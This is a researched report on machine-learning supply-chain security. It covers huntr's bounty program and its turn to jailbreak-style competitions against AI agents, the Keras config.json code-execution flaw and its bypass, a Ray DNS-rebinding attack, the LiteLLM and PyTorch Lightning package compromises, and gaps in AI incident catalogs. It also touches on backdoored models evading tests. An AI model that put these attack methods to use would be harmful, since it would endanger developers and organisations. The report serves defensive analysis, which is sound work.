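Palo Alto Networks acquired huntr in July 2025 and now uses its findings in a commercial product that checks models for malicious content. The company's *Reporting New Threats* gives the number of huntr researchers as more than 16,000.

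In June 2026 huntr became mainly a competition site. In the new format, described in huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, contestants write prompts to make an AI agent, such as a simulated brokerage assistant, do something forbidden. Huntr stopped accepting reports about open-source software on June 30 and locked the existing ones on July 31. It kept a separate program for flaws in model file formats. Contestants only send inputs to a finished agent, so the competitions will add nothing to the record of attacks on training pipelines.

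### From submission to publication

The closed program's rules, as they stood in September 2025, are in Huntr's *Participation Guidelines*. Suppose a researcher found a flaw in a tracking server, a program that logs training runs and often stores the resulting models. The report would have gone through these steps:

1. The researcher filled in a form and attached a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the flaw on a copy of the software that they had installed themselves. Only the researcher, the software's maintainers and huntr's staff could see the report.
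2. Huntr invited the maintainers to confirm or reject the flaw. If they did not respond, huntr's staff reviewed it within 45 days.
3. If the flaw was valid, huntr paid the researcher and, where appropriate, assigned a CVE identifier.
4. The maintainers were encouraged to fix the flaw, and huntr paid whoever supplied the fix.
5. Huntr queued the report for publication 90 days after submission, although maintainers could ask for more time.

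Huntr could therefore publish a report whether or not the vulnerability had been fixed. Earlier, it had generally waited for a fix, and in 2023 it said one of its next goals was to go public when maintainers were uncooperative.

Maintainers also had a say in whether a flaw got a CVE. Huntr generally respected a refusal but could overrule it if the flaw put many users at serious risk.

Huntr's rules excluded several routes into a training pipeline. The platform typically rejected reports about live websites, leaked keys and anything outside a program's code, so it would have rejected a report of the misconfigured server and exposed credentials at Clearview AI. It usually marked flaws in the automated systems that test and publish software as "informational", which meant no bounty unless the maintainers asked for the report to be validated. It treated most libraries that open pickle files on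 a user's own machine the same way. This would probably have included the leaf firm's leafload package, which runs commands hidden in checkpoints, even though it is an obvious danger to anyone who downloads models.

The model-file program fills part of that gap. It covers files that run code when loaded and models with hidden malicious behavior. Huntr's *Select your report type* lists rewards of up to $3,000 for a flaw in a model file format and up to $1,500 for one in an open-source repository. Huntr's *New top bounty* caps rewards for pickle files, whose dangers are well known, at $1,500.

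However, huntr does not promise a CVE or a publication date for these reports. Under its *Participation Terms*, researchers assign their rights in a report to Palo Alto Networks and agree not to disclose it to third parties. Huntr usually validates reports itself. A researcher could therefore receive $3,000 for finding a serious flaw in a model format without the flaw becoming public.

### What a paid report proves

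A paid report is good evidence that a particular version of a program had a flaw. It is stronger evidence than an automated scanner's warning because the researcher had to demonstrate the flaw, and a maintainer or a member of huntr's staff had to accept the demonstration.

A huntr report does not show that an attack took place, or even that any company ran the software in a way that exposed the flaw. A path into a tracking server is of little use to an outsider if every firm keeps its server on a private network. Evidence of exploitation has to come from other sources, such as CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. CISA added one flaw in the tracking program MLflow to that list in August 2026, according to *lfprojects mlflow Vulnerabilities*.

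The severity score is less reliable than the finding itself. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) studied 240 huntr reports whose scores had been agreed on by the software's maintainers and the researchers who filed them. They note that researchers usually earn more for severe flaws, and that reports routinely describe what a flaw "could" lead to. Under the scoring system, CVSS, the score should instead reflect what the report substantiates. The two published severity labels differed in three of the four reports they examined more closely.

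A rejected report is also weak evidence that the software is safe. Huntr could reject a real weakness because it was out of scope or because the maintainers considered the behavior intentional, as Anyscale did with Ray.

### A Keras file that runs commands

CVE-2025-1550 shows how a flaw in a file format can expose a training pipeline to attack. Keras, a popular open-source library for building and training neural networks, saves a model as a .keras file, which is a compressed archive of three files. One contains the learned parameters, another describes the archive, and config.json describes the model's structure. Config.json is plain text, so it looks much safer than a pickle file.

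Keras rebuilds a saved model from config.json, which names the Python code for each part of the model and the settings to pass to it. This code is normally Keras's own. In vulnerable versions, an attacker could edit the file to name another Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer. When the victim loaded the model, Keras imported that function and ran it with the attacker's settings. This worked even with Keras's "safe mode" on, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025).

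Opening a stranger's Keras model would have been as dangerous for the leaf firm as opening a malicious checkpoint with leafload, and the model could still have classified leaves correctly afterward.

The flaw also shows how records diverge. In *Inside CVE-2025-1550*, Akçam describes finding it while working on huntr's model-file program, and huntr adds that this was before Google filed the CVE. But Google assigned the identifier and credited a different researcher, Gabriele Digregorio. The two researchers may have found it independently. Either way, a search for CVEs that huntr issued would miss this flaw, and adding huntr's reports to the CVE list would count it twice.

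It is unclear which version fixed the vulnerability. MITRE lists versions before 3.8.0 as affected, while GitHub's advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *ghsa-48g7-3x6r-xfhp* (2025), lists 3.9 as the first fixed version. A team using 3.8 therefore can't tell from these records whether it is affected. The advisory also recommends loading models only from trusted sources, which is sensible but would make public registries much less useful.

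In August 2025 a second advisory reported that the fix could be bypassed by misusing functions built into Keras. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) gives the bypass a severity of 8.8 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original flaw. Part of the difference may come from scoring, because the two advisories use different versions of CVSS and the first classifies the attack as local while the second classifies it as network-based. Both attacks require the victim to load a malicious file.

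Keras has had several such problems. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) identifies seven Keras CVEs relevant to malicious models and places them in the loading phase. A company that opens a downloaded model on an unprotected machine to test its answers can therefore be attacked before the test begins.

### What 6,427 reports show

The largest study of huntr's reports is a 2025 conference poster by Ayala and Garcia, *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*. They collected 6,427 reports from the website. The AI reports date from September 30, 2023, to February 25, 2025, after Protect AI had narrowed the platform to AI software. They compared these with reports on other software from September 2021 to September 2023.

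The five most common types of flaw in AI software were:

| Flaw | What an attacker can do | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the folder a program should use | 11.3% |
| Improper access control | Use data or functions meant for someone else | 7.6% |
| Denial of service | Overload a program so that it stops working | 5.9% |
| Operating-system command injection | Run commands on the machine | 5.5% |
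| Stored cross-site scripting | Plant a script that runs in other users' browsers | 4.2% |

All five are familiar from ordinary web software. Ayala and Garcia note that the results differ from expert lists of machine learning risks, such as the one from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. This difference does not show that the experts were wrong, because huntr's rules required a flaw in a program's code. Data poisoning, for example, usually exploits a developer's trust in outside data instead.

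*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 295 GitHub security advisories for software that uses language models. Code injection was the most frequent flaw, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. The study found no coding weakness specific to language models. An intruder who knows nothing about machine learning could steal a training dataset through a path traversal flaw in the server that stores it.

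Ayala and Garcia also found that AI flaws were more severe than other flaws, took longer to review and were much less likely to have been fixed. An earlier study, *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2025), provides some of the best comparison figures. It covers 4,033 reports from huntr and another bounty platform, HackerOne.

| Measure | AI software on huntr | Comparison |
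|---|---|---|
| Low severity | 2.1% | 11.8% of the earlier bounty reports |
| Medium severity | 25.7% | 44.4% of the earlier bounty reports |
| High severity | 48.6% | 34.4% of the earlier bounty reports |
| Critical severity | 23.6% | 8.9% of the earlier bounty reports |
| Reviewed within two weeks | 2.2% | 51.5% of the earlier bounty reports |
| Fixed | 50.5% | 99.7% of non-AI flaws on huntr |

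Ayala and Garcia found that 72.2 percent of huntr reports on AI software were rated High or Critical, compared with 24.6 percent of the NVD's entries for 2022. However, bounty hunters have a reason to look for severe flaws and to describe them as severe, so a fairer comparison is with the earlier bounty reports, 43 percent of which were rated High or Critical. The NVD figures also have no separate Critical category, which suggests that they come from an older version of CVSS. AI software may still have worse flaws, but the gap is smaller than the NVD comparison suggests.

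Review of an AI report took 85.7 days on average, and 81.5 percent of reviews fell in the band ending at three months. This cluster probably reflects huntr's rule of publishing after 90 days. If so, the average reflects when huntr closed the report rather than how long anyone spent examining the flaw. A change in the platform's procedure could explain much of the difference in review times, which Ayala and Garcia take as a sign that AI flaws are slower to resolve.

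The same problem affects the most striking result, that maintainers had fixed only 50.5 percent of the AI flaws but 99.7 percent of the others. Ayala and colleagues state in the earlier study that huntr did not publish reported flaws until maintainers had fixed them. A sample of public reports from that period would therefore contain almost only fixed flaws, however many unfixed ones huntr held privately. Under the later rules, unfixed flaws became public too. The AI reports were also newer, so maintainers had had less time to deal with them.

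The figure of 50.5 percent is still worrying, because it means huntr had published the details of many unfixed flaws where any attacker could read them. But it is not good evidence that AI maintainers are half as likely to fix a flaw as other maintainers. A fair test would compare AI and non-AI projects over the same period, with the same publication rules and the same time to respond.

Ayala and Garcia also took at most the 100 most recent reports for each project, which underrepresents projects with long histories. They included reports that reviewers had marked as spam or not applicable, and they do not state how many of the 6,427 reports concern AI. In one place they give the unfixed share of non-AI flaws as 0.03 percent, but their figure of 99.7 percent fixed leaves 0.3 percent. They describe the results as preliminary. Ayala has since given a talk on the data, *Highlighting the Uniqueness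 and Prevalence of OSS AI/ML Vulnerabilities*, but no full paper appears to have followed.

### CVEs missing from the national database

Ayala and Garcia found that 44.4 percent of the AI flaws with a CVE identifier were missing from the NVD. A security team that relies on the NVD may therefore not learn that its tracking server has a flaw, even though huntr has published instructions for exploiting it. NIST's decision in 2026 to add severity scores and other details only to priority records is a different problem, because security teams can still find the records that lack those details.

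This is partly because NIST fell behind in 2024, but the earlier study points to a more general cause. Most of the gaps came from bottlenecks between assigning an identifier and publishing its record. Ayala and colleagues found 47 vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers but no NVD entry and reported them to MITRE, after which 12 appeared immediately. Huntr could show a CVE number on its own site before the record had reached the central list.

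This measurement can easily go wrong. In that study, GitHub's metadata suggested that 32.9 percent of the security advisories with CVEs were missing from the NVD, but the figure fell to 0.8 percent when the researchers looked up the identifiers directly. The poster does not explain how Ayala and Garcia checked their 44.4 percent figure. Many of the missing records may also have appeared since February 2025, so the figure may not reflect the current gap.

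### Training tools or chat applications?

Huntr's reports cover everything from data collection to chat websites, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown. The monthly batches that Protect AI announced allow a rough estimate. Protect AI's *february vulnerability report*, SecurityWeek's account of another batch and BeyondMachines' *Multiple flaws found in AI systems, at least 16 critical* name 15 different products between them:

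| Main use | Products | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data, training models, tracking runs or storing results | Scrapy, Transformers, Deep Java Library, MLflow, ZenML | 5 |
| Running finished models | Triton, TorchServe, BentoML, LocalAI | 4 |
| Chat applications, interfaces, and tools for building or monitoring them | Lunary, LoLLMs, AnythingLLM, Gradio, LlamaIndex, Qdrant | 6 |

By this count, a third of the products belong to the training pipeline. Some of the classifications are debatable, since Transformers and Deep Java Library can run finished models as well as train them.

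The training pipeline probably accounts for a smaller share of reports than of products. The products for which huntr has issued the most CVEs are Lunary, LoLLMs and AnythingLLM, all in the last group. MLflow, probably the best-known tracking program, had 78 CVEs from all issuers. Even if huntr had issued all of them, they would be only about 10 percent of its 758. A fifth to a third of reports seems a reasonable guess for the training pipeline, but a firm number would require classifying the CVE records one by one.

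The flaws in this smaller group can be serious. Protect AI's own researchers found one in MLflow that could have given an attacker full access to a company's cloud account, along with its data and models. In the February batch, a huntr researcher showed that a malicious file on Hugging Face could take over the machine of someone using Transformers, and might spread from there. By contrast, one LoLLMs report listed by Vulners, a vulnerability search service, described a flaw that let users accept friend requests addressed to other people, yet it counts the same as the others in a total of reports.

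### Machine-written reports

Language models have made it much easier to write a report that looks convincing. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that popular projects used to receive two or three reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once. At two to eight hours each, checking a hundred reports would take a full-time maintainer five weeks to five months. Many submitters can't answer follow-up questions about the flaw they reported.

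The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, had stopped accepting huntr's reports by June 2026. The foundation's *huntr.com discontinued* explains that researchers who used huntr were bypassing its official reporting process. The foundation had still looked at their reports periodically as a courtesy, until "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". Huntr also lacked a good way for Apache's software to manage the reports automatically.

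Most of the reports Apache received through its own process also involved language models, and it did not object to AI assistance as such, but it found huntr's reports especially "sloppy". The difference may be due to money, because huntr paid for reports and Apache does not. Researchers could still send their findings through Apache's official channel, but without a bounty.

Apache told huntr of its decision and received no response. Huntr later cited the burden on maintainers as a major reason for closing the open-source program, but its announcement mentions neither Apache nor machine-written reports. Arntz (2026), in *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions*, reports that Google had similar trouble and froze submissions of product vulnerabilities to its own open-source program in October.

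The flood of reports makes the number of submissions a poor measure of how many distinct flaws researchers have found. Of eight consecutive reports about MLflow on Huntr's website, from March 31 to April 18, 2026, seven were marked as duplicates and the researcher had withdrawn the other. Counting distinct, accepted flaws would avoid this problem but would require access to the reports.

That access may not last. Huntr guaranteed researchers and maintainers access to their old reports only until August 30, 2026, and warned that the data might be unavailable after the end of October. Reports its staff had not finished processing by July 31 will stay private. Published CVE records will remain, but they are usually much shorter than the reports and often leave out the demonstration that persuaded a reviewer to pay.

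## Which known compromises of machine learning software do the AI catalogs miss?

Attackers have inserted malicious code into installations of at least four widely used AI tools: PyTorch's nightly build, the Ultralytics model package, LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning. In the July 2026 release of ATLAS, 21 case studies involve a training pipeline or a tampered component of an AI product, but only the PyTorch entry covers one of these four compromises.

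Most public information about the LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning attacks comes from records that cover software in general. Unlike huntr's reports, some of those records also include evidence that somebody has exploited a flaw.

### What the general records require

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. Federal civilian agencies must fix the flaws on it by set deadlines. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, the agency adds a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence shows that someone has exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update from the supplier.

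These conditions leave out many attacks. An intruder who logs in to the leaf firm's storage with a stolen password hasn't exploited a flaw that could have a CVE identifier. Under the CVE rules, a fake package that a stranger uploads to a public index usually doesn't get an identifier either. A hijacked package can get one, so it can be listed in KEV.

CISA counts a flaw as exploited when someone has run malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. It also counts failed attempts, including attacks on honeypots and on machines that turn out not to be vulnerable. It doesn't count scanning for a flaw, security research or published demonstrations. A KEV entry is therefore good evidence that a real attacker tried to use a flaw, but not that anyone lost data.

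KEV is also incomplete by design. runZero's *KEVology* explains that the catalog exists to help agencies decide what to fix first, not to list every exploited flaw. CISA (2026) extended this prioritization in June with a directive that requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest.

GitHub advisories and OSV records can exist without any evidence of an attack. A project's maintainers can publish an advisory on its GitHub page for either a coding mistake or a malicious release. OSV collects advisories from other databases and stores the affected versions in a standard format, so that a program can compare them with what a company has installed. Analysts have to read the text of an OSV record to find out whether it describes an attack or an ordinary flaw, such as the one that let attackers get around the Keras fix. A record of a malicious release is evidence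 of an attack even if nobody installed the package, because somebody must have published the malicious code.

### AI tools in KEV

At least seven KEV entries concern flaws in AI tools. CISA added six of them between May and September 2026.

| Tool | Main use | Flaw | Added to KEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Building AI agents | CVE-2025-3248 | May 5, 2025 |
| LiteLLM | Sending requests to language models | CVE-2026-42208 | May 2026 |
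| LiteLLM | Sending requests to language models | CVE-2026-42271 | June 8, 2026 |
| Langflow | Building AI agents | CVE-2026-9198 | August 2026 |
| Ray | Spreading computing jobs over many machines | CVE-2025-62593 | August 17, 2026 |
| MLflow | Tracking training runs and storing models | CVE-2026-64849 | August 19, 2026 |
| LiteLLM | Sending requests to language models | A third flaw | September 2, 2026 |

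Five of the seven entries concern Langflow and LiteLLM, which developers mainly use to build products on top of finished models. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys told SC Media that attackers had used the first Langflow flaw to install reverse shells and cryptocurrency miners (*Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list*). The second Langflow flaw lets people run code without logging in, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026).

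The first LiteLLM flaw was in the code that checks users' keys, and it gave attackers access to the database behind that check. Attackers began to exploit it within days of its publication, according to Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (2026). The second flaw allowed command injection (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns*, 2026). CISA added the third in a batch of flaws that also included one in Starlette, a general web framework (eSecurity Planet, *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Many AI products rely on general software like Starlette, so a broader definition of "AI tool" would give a higher count.

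Only Ray and MLflow normally belong to a training pipeline. The MLflow flaw affects every version before 3.15.0, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026). An attacker who got into an MLflow server might find years of trained models, or might only install a cryptocurrency miner. KEV doesn't record what attackers took, so its entry doesn't show which happened.

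The Ray flaw affected developers who ran Ray on their own laptops. It is separate from the flaw behind ShadowRay, where attackers reached clusters that companies had left open to the internet. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), written for Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, explains how it worked. Ray runs any program sent to its Jobs API, so it needed a way to ignore requests from web pages. It rejected any request whose "User-Agent" header, which identifies the program sending it, began with "Mozilla", as web browsers' headers do. But Firefox and Safari, unlike Chrome, let a page's script change that header.

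Browsers also normally stop a page at one address from interacting with a program at another. Attackers could get around this with DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat the attacker's website and the developer's own machine as the same place. If a developer visited a malicious page, or a page with a malicious advertisement, the attacker could then run commands on the developer's laptop without the developer clicking on anything.

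Anyscale fixed this flaw on November 26, 2025, and CISA added it to KEV 264 days later. Saglam accepts that the listing is accurate, whereas Anyscale had refused to call the missing check behind ShadowRay a bug. The date of the first attack isn't public, so the gap doesn't show how long attackers waited.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

The LiteLLM compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run automatically on their own code. On March 19, 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the GitHub component that runs it, so projects that asked for an older, trusted version received code that stole their credentials.

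NVD's *CVE-2026-33634* links this to an earlier break-in. Trivy's maintainers had replaced their credentials after disclosing that attack on March 1, but they did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. An attacker with a credential that still worked could have copied the new ones during the few days the replacement took.

The malicious Trivy code exposed a token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. On March 24 the attackers released LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which collected credentials and files from any machine that installed them and sent the data to a remote server. Three days later they did the same with Telnyx, a package for telephone services. Datadog Security Labs points out that these were the real projects' packages, not lookalikes. Checking LiteLLM's name and publisher would therefore not have revealed the attack. In the 2022 PyTorch attack, by contrast, the attacker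 had only needed to register an unclaimed name.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives an unusually exact timeline. The first user complaint arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package about 1 hour and 12 minutes later. The malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes in total and had more than 119,000 downloads in that time.

Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, reports a much lower count by Daniel Hnyk, of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably better, because it runs the index and carried out the quarantine itself. The two rates are fairly close, at about 780 downloads a minute for PyPI and 1,020 for Hnyk, so most of the disagreement is over how long the versions were available. Neither figure is a count of victims, because automated systems often download a package again each time they run, and one company could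 account for hundreds of downloads.

PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations did not specify a version and fetched the latest one. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, of which 88 percent would have accepted the malicious versions. A firm could therefore have installed LiteLLM that day without knowing it. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore very recent releases. A delay of three days would have blocked both malicious versions.

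PyPI reports no effect on training. Since LiteLLM sends requests to existing models, the attack reached a training pipeline only if an affected machine also held training data or code, or the keys to them. Some probably did, but there is no public count.

More is known about what the attackers did next. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) describes Google's investigations of the group, often called TeamPCP. Google saw the group try to move from compromised AI software into the rest of its victims' networks. The group made money by selling stolen data or working with ransomware and extortion gangs. It would therefore have had a reason to steal a valuable model but little reason to corrupt one.

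### PyTorch Lightning, April 2026

PyTorch Lightning automates routine parts of training a model, such as saving checkpoints and dividing the work among processors. A machine with it installed is therefore much more likely to hold training data than one with LiteLLM.

On April 30, 2026, Lightning AI announced on GitHub, in *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained malicious code, which seemed to be collecting credentials. The developers had the versions quarantined and replaced their publishing credentials. They told users to return to version 2.6.1, replace every key and token that the malware might have accessed, and rebuild affected machines from a clean copy. Sonatype warned in *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* that deleting the package would not be enough, because the malware might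 already have downloaded other programs.

The developers were still investigating how the attackers got in when they last updated the notice, on May 12. The notice doesn't give the number of downloads or the hours when the versions were available, and it mentions no altered model or disrupted training run. The attack happened during TeamPCP's campaign, which Vanderlee and Carrera date from February to May, but the timing alone doesn't show who was responsible.

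The notice then spread from one database to another. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026) is dated May 7, a week after the attack. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), imported from a database of Python advisories, followed on June 29, 60 days after the attack. OSV also imports GitHub's advisories directly, so a copy under GitHub's own number may have appeared there sooner.

The text of the OSV record mentions both malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, but its list of affected versions contains only 2.6.3, so a scanner that relied on the list would accept 2.6.2. OSV also files the record under "pytorch-lightning", while Sonatype tells users to remove "lightning". A scanner that looks for exact names would need a record for each.

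### Which lists include these attacks?

In the table below, "in scope" means that AVID's rules would allow an entry, whether or not AVID has one. The AI Incident Database row is also based on that database's published rules, which its editors might interpret differently. Delays run from the date of the attack.

| | PyTorch nightly build | LiteLLM | PyTorch Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of attack | December 25, 2022 | March 24, 2026 | April 30, 2026 |
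| Way in | False package with a dependency's name | Publishing token exposed through Trivy | Unknown |
| Time available | About five days | 2 hours 32 minutes | Not published |
| What the malware took | System details, keys and small files | Credentials and files | Probably credentials |
| Known effect on training | None | None | None |
| ATLAS, July 2026 release | AML.CS0015 | No match | No match |
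| AVID | AVID-2023-V015 | In scope | In scope |
| AI Incident Database | Probably ineligible | Depends on whether AI helped cause it | Depends on the way in |
| General records | PyTorch's notice, 5 days | KEV, 2 days, under Trivy; Python advisory, at most 9 days | GitHub advisory, same day; GitLab, 7 days; OSV, 60 days |

The LiteLLM attack is easy to miss in KEV. A search for "LiteLLM" returns the three flaws CISA added between May and September, all unrelated to the March compromise. That attack falls under the Trivy entry, which CISA added on March 26. NVD has since added the two malicious LiteLLM versions to the Trivy entry's affected products, so a search by product works better in NVD.

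The July release omits the LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning compromises, although MITRE had four months to add the first and three to add the second. MITRE was publishing monthly updates and had already accepted similar cases, such as the fake email connector for Postmark. It may still add both, since it often records attacks a year or more after they happen. The entry for the attack on PyTorch itself has the wrong creation date, so we don't know how long MITRE took to add it.

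Whether the LiteLLM attack belongs in the AI Incident Database depends on whether an AI system helped to cause it. PyPI and NVD don't mention one, and LiteLLM being an AI tool isn't enough, since the same method worked on a telephone package. But the attack grew out of the earlier break-in at Trivy, and if an AI system played a part there, the case might qualify. The database does have an entry for the packages that ChatGPT invented, which the MITRE ATLAS case study on them cites as Incident 731. In that case, a chatbot's mistake led developers to the packages. The PyTorch Lightning attack might also qualify if the attackers got in by manipulating an AI agent, as in the Cline case.

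ATLAS thus includes one of the four compromises named at the start. Four cases are too few for a reliable percentage. All four involved popular software, and attacks on popular software attract the most attention, so ATLAS probably covers attacks on obscure training tools less well.

### How common are malicious packages?

Vanderlee and Carrera distinguish between two kinds of attack on software suppliers. In the first, attackers compromise open-source packages, code repositories or developers' tools. Google has seen these attacks increase sharply since the start of 2025. In the second, attackers tamper with a supplier's source code or the system that delivers its updates, as Russian spies did to SolarWinds in 2020. Google still considers the second kind rare and knows of only a handful of cases from 2025 and early 2026, most of them espionage against a few chosen targets.

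Tampering with established software is not rare. Google puts attacks like the one on LiteLLM, a well-established package, in the growing category, which is the relevant one for a firm that trains models with open-source packages. In March 2026, North Korean hackers inserted a malicious dependency into axios, an established JavaScript package with more than 100 million downloads a week. The malicious versions were on npm, the main public index for JavaScript packages, for less than three hours, but Google still helped affected customers in at least 13 countries.

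The Open Source Security Foundation's count of malicious packages rose by 1,444 percent from 2024 to 2025. Better detection may explain part of the increase, so the number of attacks may have grown less. Most malicious packages on PyPI are new uploads under invented or misspelled names, according to PyPI, and many may never compromise anyone.

*Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (Niloy, 2026) provides a more selective list of 999 supply-chain incidents from 2018 to 2026, drawn from sources including GitHub advisories, KEV and security companies' reports. The paper also cites a count of more than 1.2 million malicious packages across the main public indexes. The number of incidents listed is less than 0.1% of that count, but the list is almost 15 times as long as all of ATLAS.

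The purpose of the list was to test how well language models can sort attacks into five categories, and each category has about 200 entries:

- 224 packages that run malicious code when someone installs or builds them
- 200 packages with lookalike names
- 198 cases of "Trojan Source", in which invisible characters make code behave differently from how it looks
- 192 attacks on the automated systems that build and release software, which Niloy calls "pipeline poisoning"
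- 185 cases of dependency confusion

Equal groups are convenient for testing a classifier, but their sizes don't show how common each attack is. Niloy still attributes the first group's slightly larger size to how often that attack occurs in the real world. The term "pipeline poisoning" is also misleading, because it refers to software release systems and not specifically to training.

Niloy describes all 999 entries as verified real-world incidents. However, of the six examples the paper discusses in detail, two are researchers' demonstrations and a third is a flaw that researchers disclosed. ATLAS would probably label the demonstrations Exercises. One person assigned all the categories, and the perfect consistency score comes from that person labeling the same 50 entries twice, three days apart. The totals are also unreliable, since one table has 287 incidents from PyPI and another has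 236, and the rows of the second add up to 698 instead of 999. The list is useful for finding cases to read, but not for calculating what share of attacks involve machine learning.

### Estimating how many attacks are missing

By comparing two incomplete lists, researchers can sometimes estimate how many events are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count the fish in a pond. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about a quarter of all the fish.

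For attacks, the first list plays the part of the first catch and the second list the part of the second. Let n1 be the number of attacks on the first list, n2 the number on the second and m the number on both. The Chapman formula estimates the total as

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

The added ones reduce the error in small samples, and they keep the formula usable when the lists have nothing in common.

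Suppose one catalog has 20 attacks, another has 15, and five are in both. Together they contain 30 different attacks. The formula gives an estimated total of 21 × 16/6 − 1 = 55 attacks, so an estimated 25 are in neither catalog.

This only works if an attack's presence in one catalog makes it no more or less likely to be in the other. Copying breaks that assumption. If the second catalog's editors copy five more entries from the first, they have 20 entries, ten of them shared, and the estimate falls to 21 × 21/11 − 1, or about 39. If they copy every entry they lacked, they have 30 entries, 20 of them shared, and the estimate is exactly 30. That equals the number of attacks already in the two catalogs, so none appear to be missing, even though nobody has discovered a new one.

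AVID has copied at least one entry from ATLAS, and the ATLAS entry on Tay cites the entries in both AVID and the AI Incident Database. Even without copying, catalogs can depend on each other because their editors read the same news. A famous attack is likely to appear in both catalogs, while an obscure one is likely to appear in neither. This increases the overlap and again makes the estimate too low.

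Different entry rules have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. The AI Incident Database excludes many of the attacks that ATLAS seeks out, so a small overlap between the two catalogs may reflect their rules rather than a large number of missing attacks. In the example, if the lists of 20 and 15 shared only one attack, the estimate would rise to 167.

The real figures are too small to give a reliable estimate. ATLAS has six Incidents that reached a training pipeline, and the list of compromised packages at the start of this section has four attacks, one of which is also in ATLAS. The formula gives an estimate of 16.5 attacks in total. If MITRE added PyTorch Lightning, the estimate would drop to about 12, even though the actual number of attacks would be the same. The lists also cover different kinds of attack, since Tay could never have appeared on a list of compromised packages.

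Even two large, independent lists would leave out attacks that neither list's sources could detect. Suppose intruders with valid passwords copied checkpoints from 100 firms, and none of the firms noticed. No maintainer would publish a notice, CISA would have no flaw to list, and no journalist would have a story. Adding these 100 thefts to the first example would raise the true total from 55 to 155, but the formula would still give 55.

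## What decides whether an attack enters a catalog?

An attack enters a public catalog only if somebody notices it, somebody makes it public and an editor then includes it. Each step is a filter, so the number of entries is a product:

recorded attacks = actual attacks × chance of detection × chance of disclosure once detected × chance of curation once disclosed

Suppose that attackers carry out 100 package compromises and 100 data poisonings in a year. With these hypothetical rates, the two kinds of attack leave very different records:

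| | Package compromises | Data poisonings |
|---|---|---|
| Actual attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Detected | 80 (rate 0.8) | 10 (rate 0.1) |
| Disclosed | 40 (rate 0.5) | 2 (rate 0.2) |
| Entered in the catalog | 20 (rate 0.5) | 1 (rate 0.5) |

Package compromises and data poisonings are equally common, but a reader of this catalog would think compromises were 20 times as common. The editors treat both kinds alike, so the entire difference arises before any reports reach them. The catalog's single poisoning is also an average. If each of the 100 poisonings independently has a 1 percent chance of reaching the catalog, there is a 37 percent chance that the catalog contains none.

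An analyst who knew the rates could estimate the number of attacks by dividing 20 by 0.2 and 1 by 0.01, which gives 100 in each case. But nobody knows the real rates, and errors matter most where the rates are low. If the chance of detecting a poisoning were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the single entry would represent 200 attacks.

### Detection

Using stolen credentials often leaves traces. MITRE's case study on "LLMjacking" describes criminals who used stolen credentials to run language models on other people's cloud accounts and offer access to other criminals. The security company Sysdig examined the attack through the cloud service's logs. It estimated that a victim could face a bill of up to $46,000 a day for a single model, which most companies would eventually notice. An intruder who logs in and copies one file is harder to spot, but the login may still be recorded.

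Altered data may leave no comparable sign of an attack. A wrong label in the leaf firm's dataset looks like an agronomist's mistake, and a model with a backdoor can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) reported on a 2022 workshop of security specialists, AI researchers, lawyers and officials in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*. They pointed out that many security teams lack the machine learning knowledge needed to detect some attacks on AI. There was also no standard way to track datasets, models and their weaknesses. A firm that doesn't know which version of a dataset produced which model will struggle to work out when somebody changed the labels.

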